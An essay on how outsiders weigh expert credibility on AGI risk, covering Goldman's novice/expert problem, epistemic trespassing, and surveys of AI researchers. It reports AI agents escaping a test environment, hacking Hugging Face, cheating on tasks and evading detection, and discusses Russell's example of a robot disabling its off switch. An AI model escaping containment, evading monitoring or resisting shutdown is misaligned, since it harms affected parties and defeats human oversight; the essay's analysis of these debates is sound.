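# Who Is Believed About AGI Risk: Expert Credibility and the Range of Views Behind Risk Assessments

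## The public dispute over AGI risk and how outsiders can judge experts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Researchers, company heads and governments disagree about whether building one could lead to human extinction, and almost as sharply about whose opinion deserves weight. The second disagreement matters because almost no one can settle the first alone.

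Outsiders can find it hard to judge experts on AI risk because equally honoured experts disagree. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind current AI. The award is the highest honour in computer science. On 23 September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Eight days later, the magazine Fortune published an interview with LeCun. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

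Both men were discussing the same year's events. In July 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Bengio said that agents from leading companies had acted against instructions, escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. LeCun said that the agents did what people had asked of them and that the fault lay with badly designed containment. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, objected to "fear-based narratives" before the same Council, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). A reader without training in the field has confident accounts from three people who ought to know, but she could not check them against the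 technical records of the attack because she would not know what to look for.

### Terms, and what the argument is about

Definitions of AGI vary, and experts' answers about its risk change with the definition. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems that perform well across a wide range of tasks, as humans do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defined it much more strictly for the AI experts it surveyed, as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The same person could consistently call the first kind of system manageable and the second dangerous.

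An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as an irreversible tyranny. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve the term for extinction, because that is what most people in the AI debate argue about. They also found that both alarmed and sceptical writers switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without saying whether they mean the same thing.

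P(doom) is the informal name for someone's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field gives extremes of 99% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, and effectively zero for LeCun. Such figures are less informative than they seem because they often come without a date or a list of the outcomes that count. Someone who assigns a 3% probability to extinction and a further 12% to a permanent loss of human control short of extinction could truthfully report either 3% or 15%. A risk assessment is a broader judgement, by a person or group, of how likely and how severe a harm is. A technical test of a model may inform that judgement, but the test is not itself a risk assessment.

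Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two routes to extinction. In the first, people misuse AI or have an accident with it, for instance by designing a pathogen. The second requires AGI or something beyond it, and the argument for it has several steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do. Almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to keep itself running and acquire resources (instrumental convergence). A machine that can improve itself may become more capable than its makers. When they notice that its goals are wrong and try to correct it, it successfully resists. Critics reject one or another of these steps, or say that the subject distracts from harms AI does now. Field found that respondents' beliefs clustered into two outlooks, which treat AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Only 111 of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied,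 so the clusters are suggestive at best.

### Who takes part

- Machine learning researchers build or study AI systems in universities and companies. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun belong here.
- Safety researchers try to prevent harm from AI, often from systems more capable than today's. Some of them also build models, and the line between them and the first group is blurred.
- Company leaders include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of its rival Anthropic, and Delangue.
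- AI ethics scholars study the harms AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination and surveillance. Timnit Gebru, a prominent one, doubts that talk of extinction deserves its attention.
- Philosophers have worked on both sides. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed the case for concern, and David Thorstad criticises it.
- Forecasters put probabilities on future events and later check how they did.
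- Self-taught writers argue mostly online. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no degree.

Several people fit more than one category. Bengio now co-chairs a scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created. Demis Hassabis runs Google's AI unit and holds a Nobel Prize.

### From web forums to the Security Council

Concern about AGI risk predates today's AI systems. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to raise its own intelligence could set off a runaway series of improvements. In the 2000s the discussion took place mainly on mailing lists and web forums, among them LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wider readership.

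The mainstream press took up the dispute over AGI risk in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. That May, Hinton said he had left Google so he could speak about the dangers of AI without weighing the effect on the company, and many well-known researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics responded in June, when Gebru questioned at a human rights conference how seriously anyone should take such fears, and *Nature* published an editorial arguing that talk of doomsday distracted from the risks AI already posed.

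The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI risks in 2023 and another in 2024, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. In August 2025 the General Assembly voted to set up its scientific panel on AI, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*. The next month, Bengio gave the first of his two briefings to the Security Council.

Company heads spoke unusually bluntly at the UN Security Council session of September 2026. Amodei said that poorly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and Altman said that "we could lose control of the future". Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that the executives were right (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control gave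 no reason to pause development or to build new global governance. By then national governments and American states were writing their own AI policies, so legislators, like newspaper readers, had to decide which experts to believe.

### Goldman's novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out that problem in general form in *Experts* (2001), which imagines a novice who hears two putative experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field that he trusts, so he cannot check their claims against his own knowledge, as a scientist can check a colleague's. The philosopher John Hardwig had concluded that lay trust in experts is bound to be blind. Goldman replied that the novice may have reasons to believe that one expert has better grounds for her conclusion than her rival has, even though he lacks those grounds himself. He named five sources of evidence: the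 arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman distinguished two ways a novice can learn from the arguments in a debate. In the direct way, the novice becomes justified in accepting an argument's premises, sees that they support the conclusion, and believes it for that reason. This seldom works, because many premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people inside the field can tell whether they are true. In the AGI debate, anyone can see that a machine cannot finish a task once somebody has switched it off, but even experts disagree about whether training will produce machines that plan around that fact.

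The indirect way is to judge how the experts conduct the argument. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence her rival presents, while he never rebuts hers. The novice cannot tell whether her rebuttals are any good. But superior knowledge would explain the pattern, so the novice can infer that she probably understands the subject better and that her conclusion is therefore more likely to be true. Goldman warned that speed and polish are poor signs of expertise, since practised debaters have both. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects a well-prepared debater to beat a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. Public exchanges on AGI often include few rebuttals for a novice to compare. Bengio read a prepared speech and LeCun gave his verdict to a reporter, so neither had to answer the other.

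Counting heads looks easier, and Goldman used probability theory to show when it fails. Let H be the disputed claim and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. The weight of X's opinion as evidence is the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

Learning that Y agrees multiplies this by a second ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

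If Y is just as likely to follow X when H is false as when it is true, the second ratio equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Suppose X is four times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. A novice who started at even odds should then move to 80% after learning that X believes H. If Y reached the same view by separate work of equal quality, the combined ratio is 16 and the novice should move to about 94%. If Y only echoes X, the novice should stay at 80%, however many others also echo X.

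Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that deciding by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general, arguing that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Levy raises a more practical difficulty. Scientists routinely and properly rely on one another, and judging how much reliance is too much takes knowledge of the field. A long list of signatures under a warning about AI therefore means little until one knows how the signatories came to their views.

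Goldman saw degrees, posts and prizes as an indirect form of agreement, because established authorities award them to people who have mastered what those authorities consider basic. In the AGI dispute, people on both sides have received the highest award. That award recognizes achievement in deep learning, and the two sides also dispute how far such achievement extends to machines nobody has built.

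Outsiders can more easily find out about experts' interests. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies paid for. But interests help a novice choose between experts only when one side visibly has less of a conflict of interest. Amodei and Altman sell the technology they warn about, and LeCun, who says that many people in AI safety have an agenda to push, is building his own AI company.

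Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only specialists can judge today may be plain to everybody later. His example is a statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see for themselves. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right proves her expertise to people who could not follow her calculations. This test works poorly for predictions of extinction. If the pessimists are right, nobody will be left to check, and a 99% estimate with no date is compatible with each year that passes uneventfully. Observers can score only smaller predictions along the way, and it is unclear how much they can learn from those about the reliability of the larger one.

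Levy objects to all five kinds of evidence. To apply any of them carefully, a novice must already know the field, including, for example, which incentives distort its results and what counts as success in it. The novice is then judging matters outside his expertise, like a virologist who rules on whether lockdowns did more good than harm. Philosophers call this epistemic trespassing. Levy thinks that people actually use the five kinds of evidence to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones, which doesn't help someone who has no idea whom to trust or who trusted the wrong people to begin with.

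Goldman grants that these criteria filter out some bad testimony, and that seems about right for AGI. A reader can use them to set aside a commentator who has no arguments, no standing with anyone who knows the subject and a string of failed predictions, but not to choose between Bengio and LeCun. Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed" and said he had no algorithm to offer.

### Credible people and narrow sets

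The novice may judge each expert well and still hear from too narrow a set of them. Goldman touches on this problem when he discusses bias. He notes that a whole discipline can be biased, and that this can happen when it leaves out certain viewpoints and so fails to gather some of the relevant evidence, or to see why it matters. Even if every member were honest, well trained and right about most things, their agreement could still mislead, and an outsider who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong. An organiser can also make the opposite mistake by filling a panel from many professions and countries and ending up with few members who know much about AI.

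Participants in the AGI dispute often confuse whether particular experts are credible with whether the public hears a wide enough range of experts. According to Swoboda and colleagues, a 2023 *Nature* editorial complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion of AI risk. That complaint is about the range of people heard, and it could be correct even if every executive in the group had judged the risk accurately. LeCun's charge that people in AI safety have an agenda is about those people's credibility, and it leaves open whether the public hears too few kinds of critic.

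The set of experts an outsider encounters also depends on where they look. Swoboda and colleagues found plenty of scepticism about existential risk in newspapers, blogs and social media, but hardly any scholarly publications that developed it systematically. Someone who reads only journals would therefore get a different impression of informed opinion from someone who reads only newspapers. An outsider needs to know an expert's arguments, interests and past predictions to judge that expert, but judging the set requires knowing who is missing from it and whether they would have said anything different.

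## What expertise on AGI risk consists of

An outsider has to know which subjects a question covers to tell who is missing from a set of experts. "Will AGI be catastrophic?" covers several. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018), a paper on experts who pass judgement in fields where they lack competence, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls such questions "hybridized", meaning that a reliable answer takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, a question that palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on. A p(doom) combines answers to at least four questions, and anyone who wants to act on it must answer a fifth.

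### The questions inside a p(doom)

Machine learning researchers know the most about how fast AI capabilities will grow, with some help from economists who study investment and the cost of computing. They find out quickly when they are wrong, because they can test a new model the week it finishes training and can check within a year or so whether models passed an exam as forecast. They learn less about AGI itself this way, since a high test score doesn't show that a system could do a whole job, let alone most jobs.

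Alignment research, a branch of AI safety, studies what goals a trained system acquires and whether it pursues what its makers intended. Researchers can retrain a model, watch how its behaviour changes and examine its inner workings. But different goals can produce the same behaviour in a test, and today's models may be a poor guide to more capable ones. Bengio and LeCun disagreed about whether the agents that misbehaved this year had disobeyed anyone.

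Judging whether a system with harmful goals could overpower human institutions takes expertise in computer security, biological weapons, military strategy and political power. Computer security specialists learn from real attacks every day. Historians of coups and wars have a long record of humans fighting one another, but nobody has data on an adversary that can copy itself.

Political scientists, economists, lawyers and historians of technology study how governments and firms respond to danger. They get feedback slowly, and it is hard to interpret because nobody can rerun a decade without a particular law to see what difference it made. They can compare AI with earlier technologies such as nuclear power, but then they have to argue about how similar the two are.

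The last kind of expertise is in weighing rare disasters, which decision theorists, moral philosophers and risk analysts study. An insurer can check its prices for fire coverage against each year's claims. There is no similar way to check a judgment about how much to give up to avoid a 1% chance of extinction, partly because the right answer depends on values, such as how much future generations count. This expertise is mostly about how to respond to a given p(doom), though risk analysts also have views on how to assign probabilities to events that have never happened.

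The four empirical answers combine roughly as a chain. For a takeover by a system with harmful goals,

The probability of an AGI catastrophe is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier events: that a capable system exists, that it has harmful goals, that it can overpower institutions, and that governments and firms fail to prevent the catastrophe.

Suppose two experts both put the first factor at 0.8. If one puts each of the others at 0.1 and her colleague puts each at 0.9, their totals are 0.08% and about 58%. They agree completely about how fast capabilities will grow, which is where machine learning researchers get their best feedback, and still disagree enormously about the risk. (The formula leaves out misuse and accidents, which would raise both totals.)

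### Contributory and interactional expertise

The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), in *Third Wave of Science Studies*, distinguished two levels of expertise that people often conflate. Contributory expertise is enough to contribute to the science of a field, while interactional expertise is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do. In *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015), they describe interactional expertise as fluency in a field's spoken language. Contributory experts have this fluency, but a person can also acquire it through long immersion among practitioners without doing the work.

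Interactional expertise is harder to get than it sounds. Collins spent nearly a decade among physicists who study gravitational waves before he could pass for one in a test, and even then the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited out telltale differences of style. In 2000 he argued heatedly with Barry Barish, who was directing the construction of four-kilometre detectors, about whether physicists had learned enough about noise from a 40-metre prototype. Barish said that the prototype was already quiet enough and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the big detectors would run in the same configuration. They wouldn't, and Barish granted that new noise might appear, though he expected it to be a technical nuisance rather than a fundamental problem. When Collins wrote about the argument, he invited readers to work out his question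 before he revealed it. He said that those who couldn't had less interactional expertise than his clear explanations had led them to feel. A lucid book about AI risk, on either side, may likewise leave readers feeling more expert than they are.

Neither kind of expertise requires a certificate. When fallout from Chernobyl contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, in northern England, the sheep farmers knew things about grazing and rainwater that government scientists needed but were reluctant to hear. Collins and Evans count the farmers as contributory experts. They also argue that scientists have no more authority than the general public outside their own specialisms. They expect people just outside a specialism to be more certain about it than those inside, because the outsiders hear simplified accounts and miss most of the arguments.

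### Three people with a p(doom)

Ballantyne's first example of an epistemic trespasser is Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Trespassing on AGI risk is usually less blatant. Suppose a computer vision researcher puts p(doom) at 1%, a decision theorist at 20% and a full-time safety researcher at 40%.

The vision researcher has contributory expertise in training neural networks to recognize images. This helps her judge how fast capabilities will grow, although progress in image recognition may be a poor guide to progress in systems that make plans. She is trespassing on the other questions, and her most likely defence is that her skills carry over to them. Ballantyne doubts that trespassers can often rely on this defence, because psychologists have found that skills carry over less well the more the new setting differs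 from the old. In one study he cites, specialists in American history interpreted documents about the Battle of Lexington better than other historians, who in turn did better than high school students. By analogy, the vision researcher should know more than a layperson about what training does to a neural network, but less than someone who studies that for a living. There is little reason to expect her to know more than a layperson about how governments behave.

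The decision theorist can tell whether a conclusion about goal-seeking machines follows from its premises. He might prove that a system which plans far ahead towards a fixed goal would have reason to avoid being switched off, but he doesn't run the experiments that could show whether training produces such a system. Ballantyne lets experts claim, without trespassing, that something follows if another field establishes a condition. The decision theorist's proof is a claim of this kind, but his 20% estimate also includes a guess about whether the condition holds. Years of working alongside machine learning researchers might give him interactional expertise and a better guess.

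The safety researcher has the best claim to know what goals trained systems acquire, if she studies real models or uses methods that others can check. She can probably also talk fluently with other machine learning researchers. But her 40% risk estimate also depends on whether armies, banks and legislatures would stop a dangerous system, and she may know no more about those institutions than a careful newspaper reader.

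All three are trespassing in some field outside their own. Ballantyne recommends that they acquire the missing expertise, be confident only about the parts they know, or have colleagues from the other fields test their answers. Levy and Varley write in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized, but that they must also know how and to whom to defer. A p(doom) on its own doesn't show whether the person who gave it did any of this. An outsider would learn more by asking for the separate factors behind it and the source of each.

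The economics writer Noah Smith objects, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, that Ballantyne never settles who decides which intellectual territory belongs to which group, and that he neglects the good that trespassers might do. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) address part of the territorial problem in *Expertise revisited II*, where they use "technical formulation" to mean the choice of which kinds of expertise a question needs. The government scientists in Cumbria thought their problem was how long radioactive isotopes last and how they interact with soil and plants. That formulation left the farmers nothing to add, though they knew a lot about sheep farming on radioactive pasture. Similarly, the vision researcher looks like the expert if the question is what neural networks can learn to do, and the safety researcher does if it is whether people can control a system more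 capable than themselves. Collins and colleagues would leave the choice to contributory experts in the relevant domain, together with social scientists who understand it well. For AGI risk this is nearly circular, since the two sides disagree about which domain is relevant.

### Whether AI researchers are the wrong experts

Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) is 99%, argues that safety researchers are the relevant experts on AGI risk. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he observes that most AI researchers specialize in one branch of the subject, such as computer vision or knowledge representation, and that this doesn't make them experts in other branches, including safety. A software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert, and someone who knows everything about cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits. He concludes that established researchers who dismiss the risk are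 often the wrong experts to ask.

The premise is sound, and Ballantyne's account of trespassing supports it. But the argument applies to both sides. Hinton and Bengio, like LeCun, made their names in deep learning, so anyone who discounts LeCun's views for that reason must also discount their warnings, except to the extent that they have since studied safety. The comparison with emergency exits also depends on AI safety being as well established as fire safety, whose specialists have learned from real fires. Yampolskiy concedes that the evidence of risk from future superintelligent systems is weaker than the evidence about existing ones, because nobody can test systems that don't exist yet.

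Sceptics can reply that researchers in a field defined by worry about a risk cannot certify their own judgement of that risk. They can draw on Collins and Evans, who weren't writing about AI but hold that people have to decide which fields bear on a question before they decide who is an expert within each. Astrologers can recognize which of their colleagues are very good at astrology, but their approval gives nobody else a reason to consult a horoscope. Safety researchers can likewise tell which of their colleagues know the literature, but their agreement that the danger is great is weak evidence for outsiders if people who doubt the danger rarely take up the work. Yampolskiy's appeal to a "broad consensus" in the AI safety community and beyond therefore depends heavily on agreement outside that community.

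But on its own, this reply would disqualify too many people. Oncologists also build their careers around a danger, and nobody wants them vetted by people who doubt that cancer is dangerous. Outsiders can count how many patients survive, so they trust oncologists. They can check some safety research similarly, for example by testing whether a training method makes current models less deceptive, but they can't check a forecast that AGI will kill everyone. So safety researchers have earned some authority on how today's systems go wrong, and much less on how likely extinction is.

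Some computer scientists doubted that there was anything to be expert in. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in a longer survey also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote Michael Littman's 2015 remark that designing safety mechanisms for AGI was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. They answer that AI systems already operate in the world, so safety work can proceed alongside development. This answer is more persuasive in 2026 than it would have been in 2015, because researchers can now study agents that break out of test environments. Ballantyne would add that dismissing a whole field as worthless requires a good reason, and that outsiders can easily call a field degenerate even though they have trouble recognizing one that is.

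### What 111 AI experts knew and believed

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy blame the lack of urgency about AI risk on a lack of education. To test a version of that claim, Field asked AI experts what they knew about safety research as well as what they believed. Most of the people he contacted had published machine learning papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students and 20 or so of his own LinkedIn connections. He found most of his safety researchers through the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey. Respondents needed graduate-level training in machine learning or at least a year of professional experience. About two-thirds of the 111 who answered were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

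Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six of the nine show where the groups differed.

| Statement | Share of all who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
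| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

(Field's abstract gives the last figure as 78%.) The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people produced them, so any comparison with other groups is tentative. The groups differed little on whether advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves, but a great deal on whether people could simply switch them off. They may disagree less about what goals machines will acquire than about whether humans could cope with them.

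Field's two outlooks are clusters of correlated answers. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who thought AIs would lack goals of their own also tended to think the risks were overstated, to think an off switch would be enough, and to want AGI sooner. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field did not sort individuals into two camps, and many would probably fit neither. If 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least 20% thought both.

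Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that capable machines will tend to protect themselves whatever their goals. He reports in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which is wrong. The question had five possible answers, and 21% is the share who said they knew the concept well or a fair amount. Another 63%, whom Field elsewhere describes as unfamiliar with it, had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The remaining 16% must have known a little. So at least 37% had heard of instrumental convergence, plus anyone among the 63% who had "only heard" of it. The finding that most respondents knew little about the concept still holds. By comparison, 33% had at most heard of the alignment problem, and nobody was that unfamiliar with machine learning algorithms.

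Respondents who knew more about safety concepts worried more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with its premises. He calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but he reports a correlation of only −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated. At that level, familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

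Even a strong correlation would not show whether reading about AI safety makes people worry or worried people read more about it. Safety researchers also tend to know the vocabulary and be concerned, so the handful in the sample could account for part of the link. And the quiz measured whether people knew the terms rather than the ideas. Half the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although far fewer knew the term "instrumental convergence" well. Field also found that the more concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. By his reasoning, a sceptic could say that fear of AI comes from not knowing enough about how it works.

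Field ran one experiment that bears on whether sceptics doubt the risk mainly because they haven't met the arguments. He randomly assigned respondents to read a short passage, then asked for their opinions again. Three of the passages were warnings about dangerous technology: one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner describing a dramatic near future. The fourth was a magazine article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes is also a poor substitute for studying a field.

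## Credentialed practitioners and other commentators

Everyone who answered Field's survey had trained or worked in machine learning. Many people who write and speak about AGI risk have done neither, and a busy reader might decide to ignore them. Spelled out, the reasoning would be:

1. People who build AI systems understand those systems better than anyone else does.
2. Their understanding extends to the more capable systems that may come later.
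3. Commentators who don't build AI lack this understanding.
4. So readers should give commentators' risk assessments little weight.

People routinely reason this way about medicine, and it usually serves them well. Someone who shows a lump to a doctor rather than a clever friend believes that doctors are right more often, though not always. Every step of this reasoning is open to a serious objection when it is applied to AGI.

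### The case for deferring to builders

Builders know how to train a neural network, but it is less clear that they understand what they have trained. A network's abilities emerge as training adjusts billions of numbers, not from instructions that someone writes. Yudkowsky emphasizes this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of his research institute. In *The end is nigh*, a hostile review of the book, Ball (2025) agrees that nobody fully understands how current models reason or why they act as they do. Builders can answer that they only need to know more than other people, just as a brewer who can't explain the chemistry of yeast still knows better than his customers why a batch went sour.

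It is harder to show that this know-how extends to machines nobody has built. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, once compared worrying about dangerous superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yampolskiy and Ambartsoumean report that he also considers the future too uncertain for such concerns to mean much. But if the future is that uncertain, Ng's knowledge of present systems doesn't qualify him to say that later ones will be safe. Russell replied that companies are already spending heavily to develop superintelligence, and that a closer analogy would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without working out what anyone would breathe.

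Practitioners can reply that AI has so far developed fairly smoothly. In *More Was Possible*, another review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier writes that most people working on AI safety expect future systems to resemble present ones closely enough for today's research to be useful. If they are right, the people who know current systems best are better placed to understand the next ones. If there is a sharp break instead, nobody, including Yudkowsky, would have relevant experience, so practitioners would lose their advantage without outsiders gaining one.

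Most commentators lack the relevant understanding, but some have acquired interactional expertise. A doctorate in machine learning may include nothing about AGI risk. Credentials still save readers time, because telling a competent self-taught writer from a crank takes a lot of work that most readers will never do.

Even if the premises were all true, the conclusion would apply only to testimony. "I have thought about this for twenty years and I'm sure" is weak evidence from someone with no recognised expertise. But an argument with its premises laid out is equally good whoever makes it, so a reader could discard the testimony and keep the argument. Readers often can't judge the premises, though, as Goldman pointed out, and have to rely on who is speaking. Deferring to practitioners is therefore a sensible default when they agree, but they disagree about AGI risk.

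### Hinton, Bengio, Russell and LeCun

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, and Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Any sensible ranking of credentials would place the four close together. Hinton, Bengio and Russell think that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, but LeCun disagrees.

Three of these practitioners debated the risk in public and answered each other's arguments. In 2019 LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had written that people needn't fear a machine takeover because machines have no built-in drive to dominate. Russell replied on LeCun's Facebook page with a toy example, in which a robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and 0 otherwise. Someone might switch it off on the way, with probability p, but it can press a button that disables that person. Its expected reward is 1 if it presses the button and 1 − p if it doesn't. However small p is,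 the robot does better by pressing, although it has no malice and no instinct to survive.

Bengio, who had not yet begun to warn the public about extinction, asked LeCun what he thought of this. LeCun didn't dispute the mathematics. He said engineers would have to be remarkably stupid to give a powerful machine such a crude goal without safeguards, and that they could add new constraints whenever they saw it behave badly. When the conversation turned to Facebook's algorithms, which Russell had criticised for maximising clicks, LeCun said the company had stopped doing that years earlier. Russell said this supported his point, because clever engineers had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system and noticed only afterwards.

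By then, LeCun and Russell agreed about what the toy robot would do but disagreed about whether engineers will generally notice a bad objective while they can still replace it. That depends on company management and the speed of progress as much as on neural networks, and a prize for deep learning does not certify expertise in it. LeCun took the same line on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, saying that people had designed the containment badly, which implies that they could design it better. Russell could cite the same failure as evidence that leading companies do leave out safeguards LeCun thought only a fool would omit.

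Hinton's change of mind shows another limit of credentials. He told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He had also come to believe that digital minds have an advantage over biological ones, because thousands of copies can share whatever any one of them learns. His qualifications were the same before and after, so a reader who simply deferred to him would have had to change sides when he did, without knowing whether his reasons were good. Hinton's willingness to change his mind speaks well of him, but LeCun isn't necessarily stubborn for keeping his view after seeing the same systems.

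Nobody chose these four to represent AI researchers, so their three-to-one split doesn't show what most researchers think. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have also worked closely together for decades, so it is hard to say how independently Hinton and Bengio came to share their alarm.

### Company researchers and academics

Practitioners also differ in where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about recursive improvement, in which AI designs better AI. Seven worked at what the study calls frontier companies (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), and four had left one. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

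All the frontier company researchers took the scenarios seriously and said they discussed them regularly at work, with their leaders' encouragement. Academics had often given the matter little thought, and one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while the academics' views varied more and several expected major obstacles.

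The views of academics and company researchers overlapped. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual. Sixteen of the 25 interviews contain technical doubts about explosive growth, so scepticism extended beyond universities. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and the academics mostly doubted how fast this would happen. Twenty of the 25 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks.

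One possible explanation for the gap is that company researchers have better evidence than academics. A researcher who had left a frontier company said that people inside had watched the models improve for years and had seen each argument for an imminent halt turn out to be false. If that explains the gap, company researchers' forecasts deserve extra weight. Their advantage could also grow if companies or governments increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, as seventeen participants expected.

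Participants also described different cultures in universities and companies, each of which makes one opinion easier to hold. A doctoral student said that an academic who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks ridicule as "a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher said that university scientists worry about losing funding. A professor said that academics treat criticism as a sign of knowledge. In the companies, managers bring up an intelligence explosion themselves. Several interviewees said that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptics added that the companies have investors to impress. To the extent that culture and recruitment explain the gap between the two groups, neither group's typical opinion is much evidence about AI.

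The four people who had left frontier companies provide a rough test of whether access to unreleased models explains employees' views, because they once had that access but no longer work in the companies' culture. Field and colleagues found that their views of the path ahead were mixed. If access were the whole explanation, their views should be closer to those of current employees. But four is a tiny number, and some may have left because they already disagreed with their colleagues. Their inside knowledge was also going out of date. A better test would be to give sceptical academics access to the same models for a year and then interview them again.

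The study has other weaknesses. The team invited 182 researchers and 25 (14%) agreed, ten of whom came through referrals and professional contacts. Field devised the coding categories alone, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the interviews the same way. For the charts that compare the groups, the team had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classify the transcripts, although Anthropic employees were among the participants. The quotations are probably more reliable than the counts. They show that some people in each group attribute the other group's views to its culture, but not that culture is the cause.

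### How reviewers treated Yudkowsky

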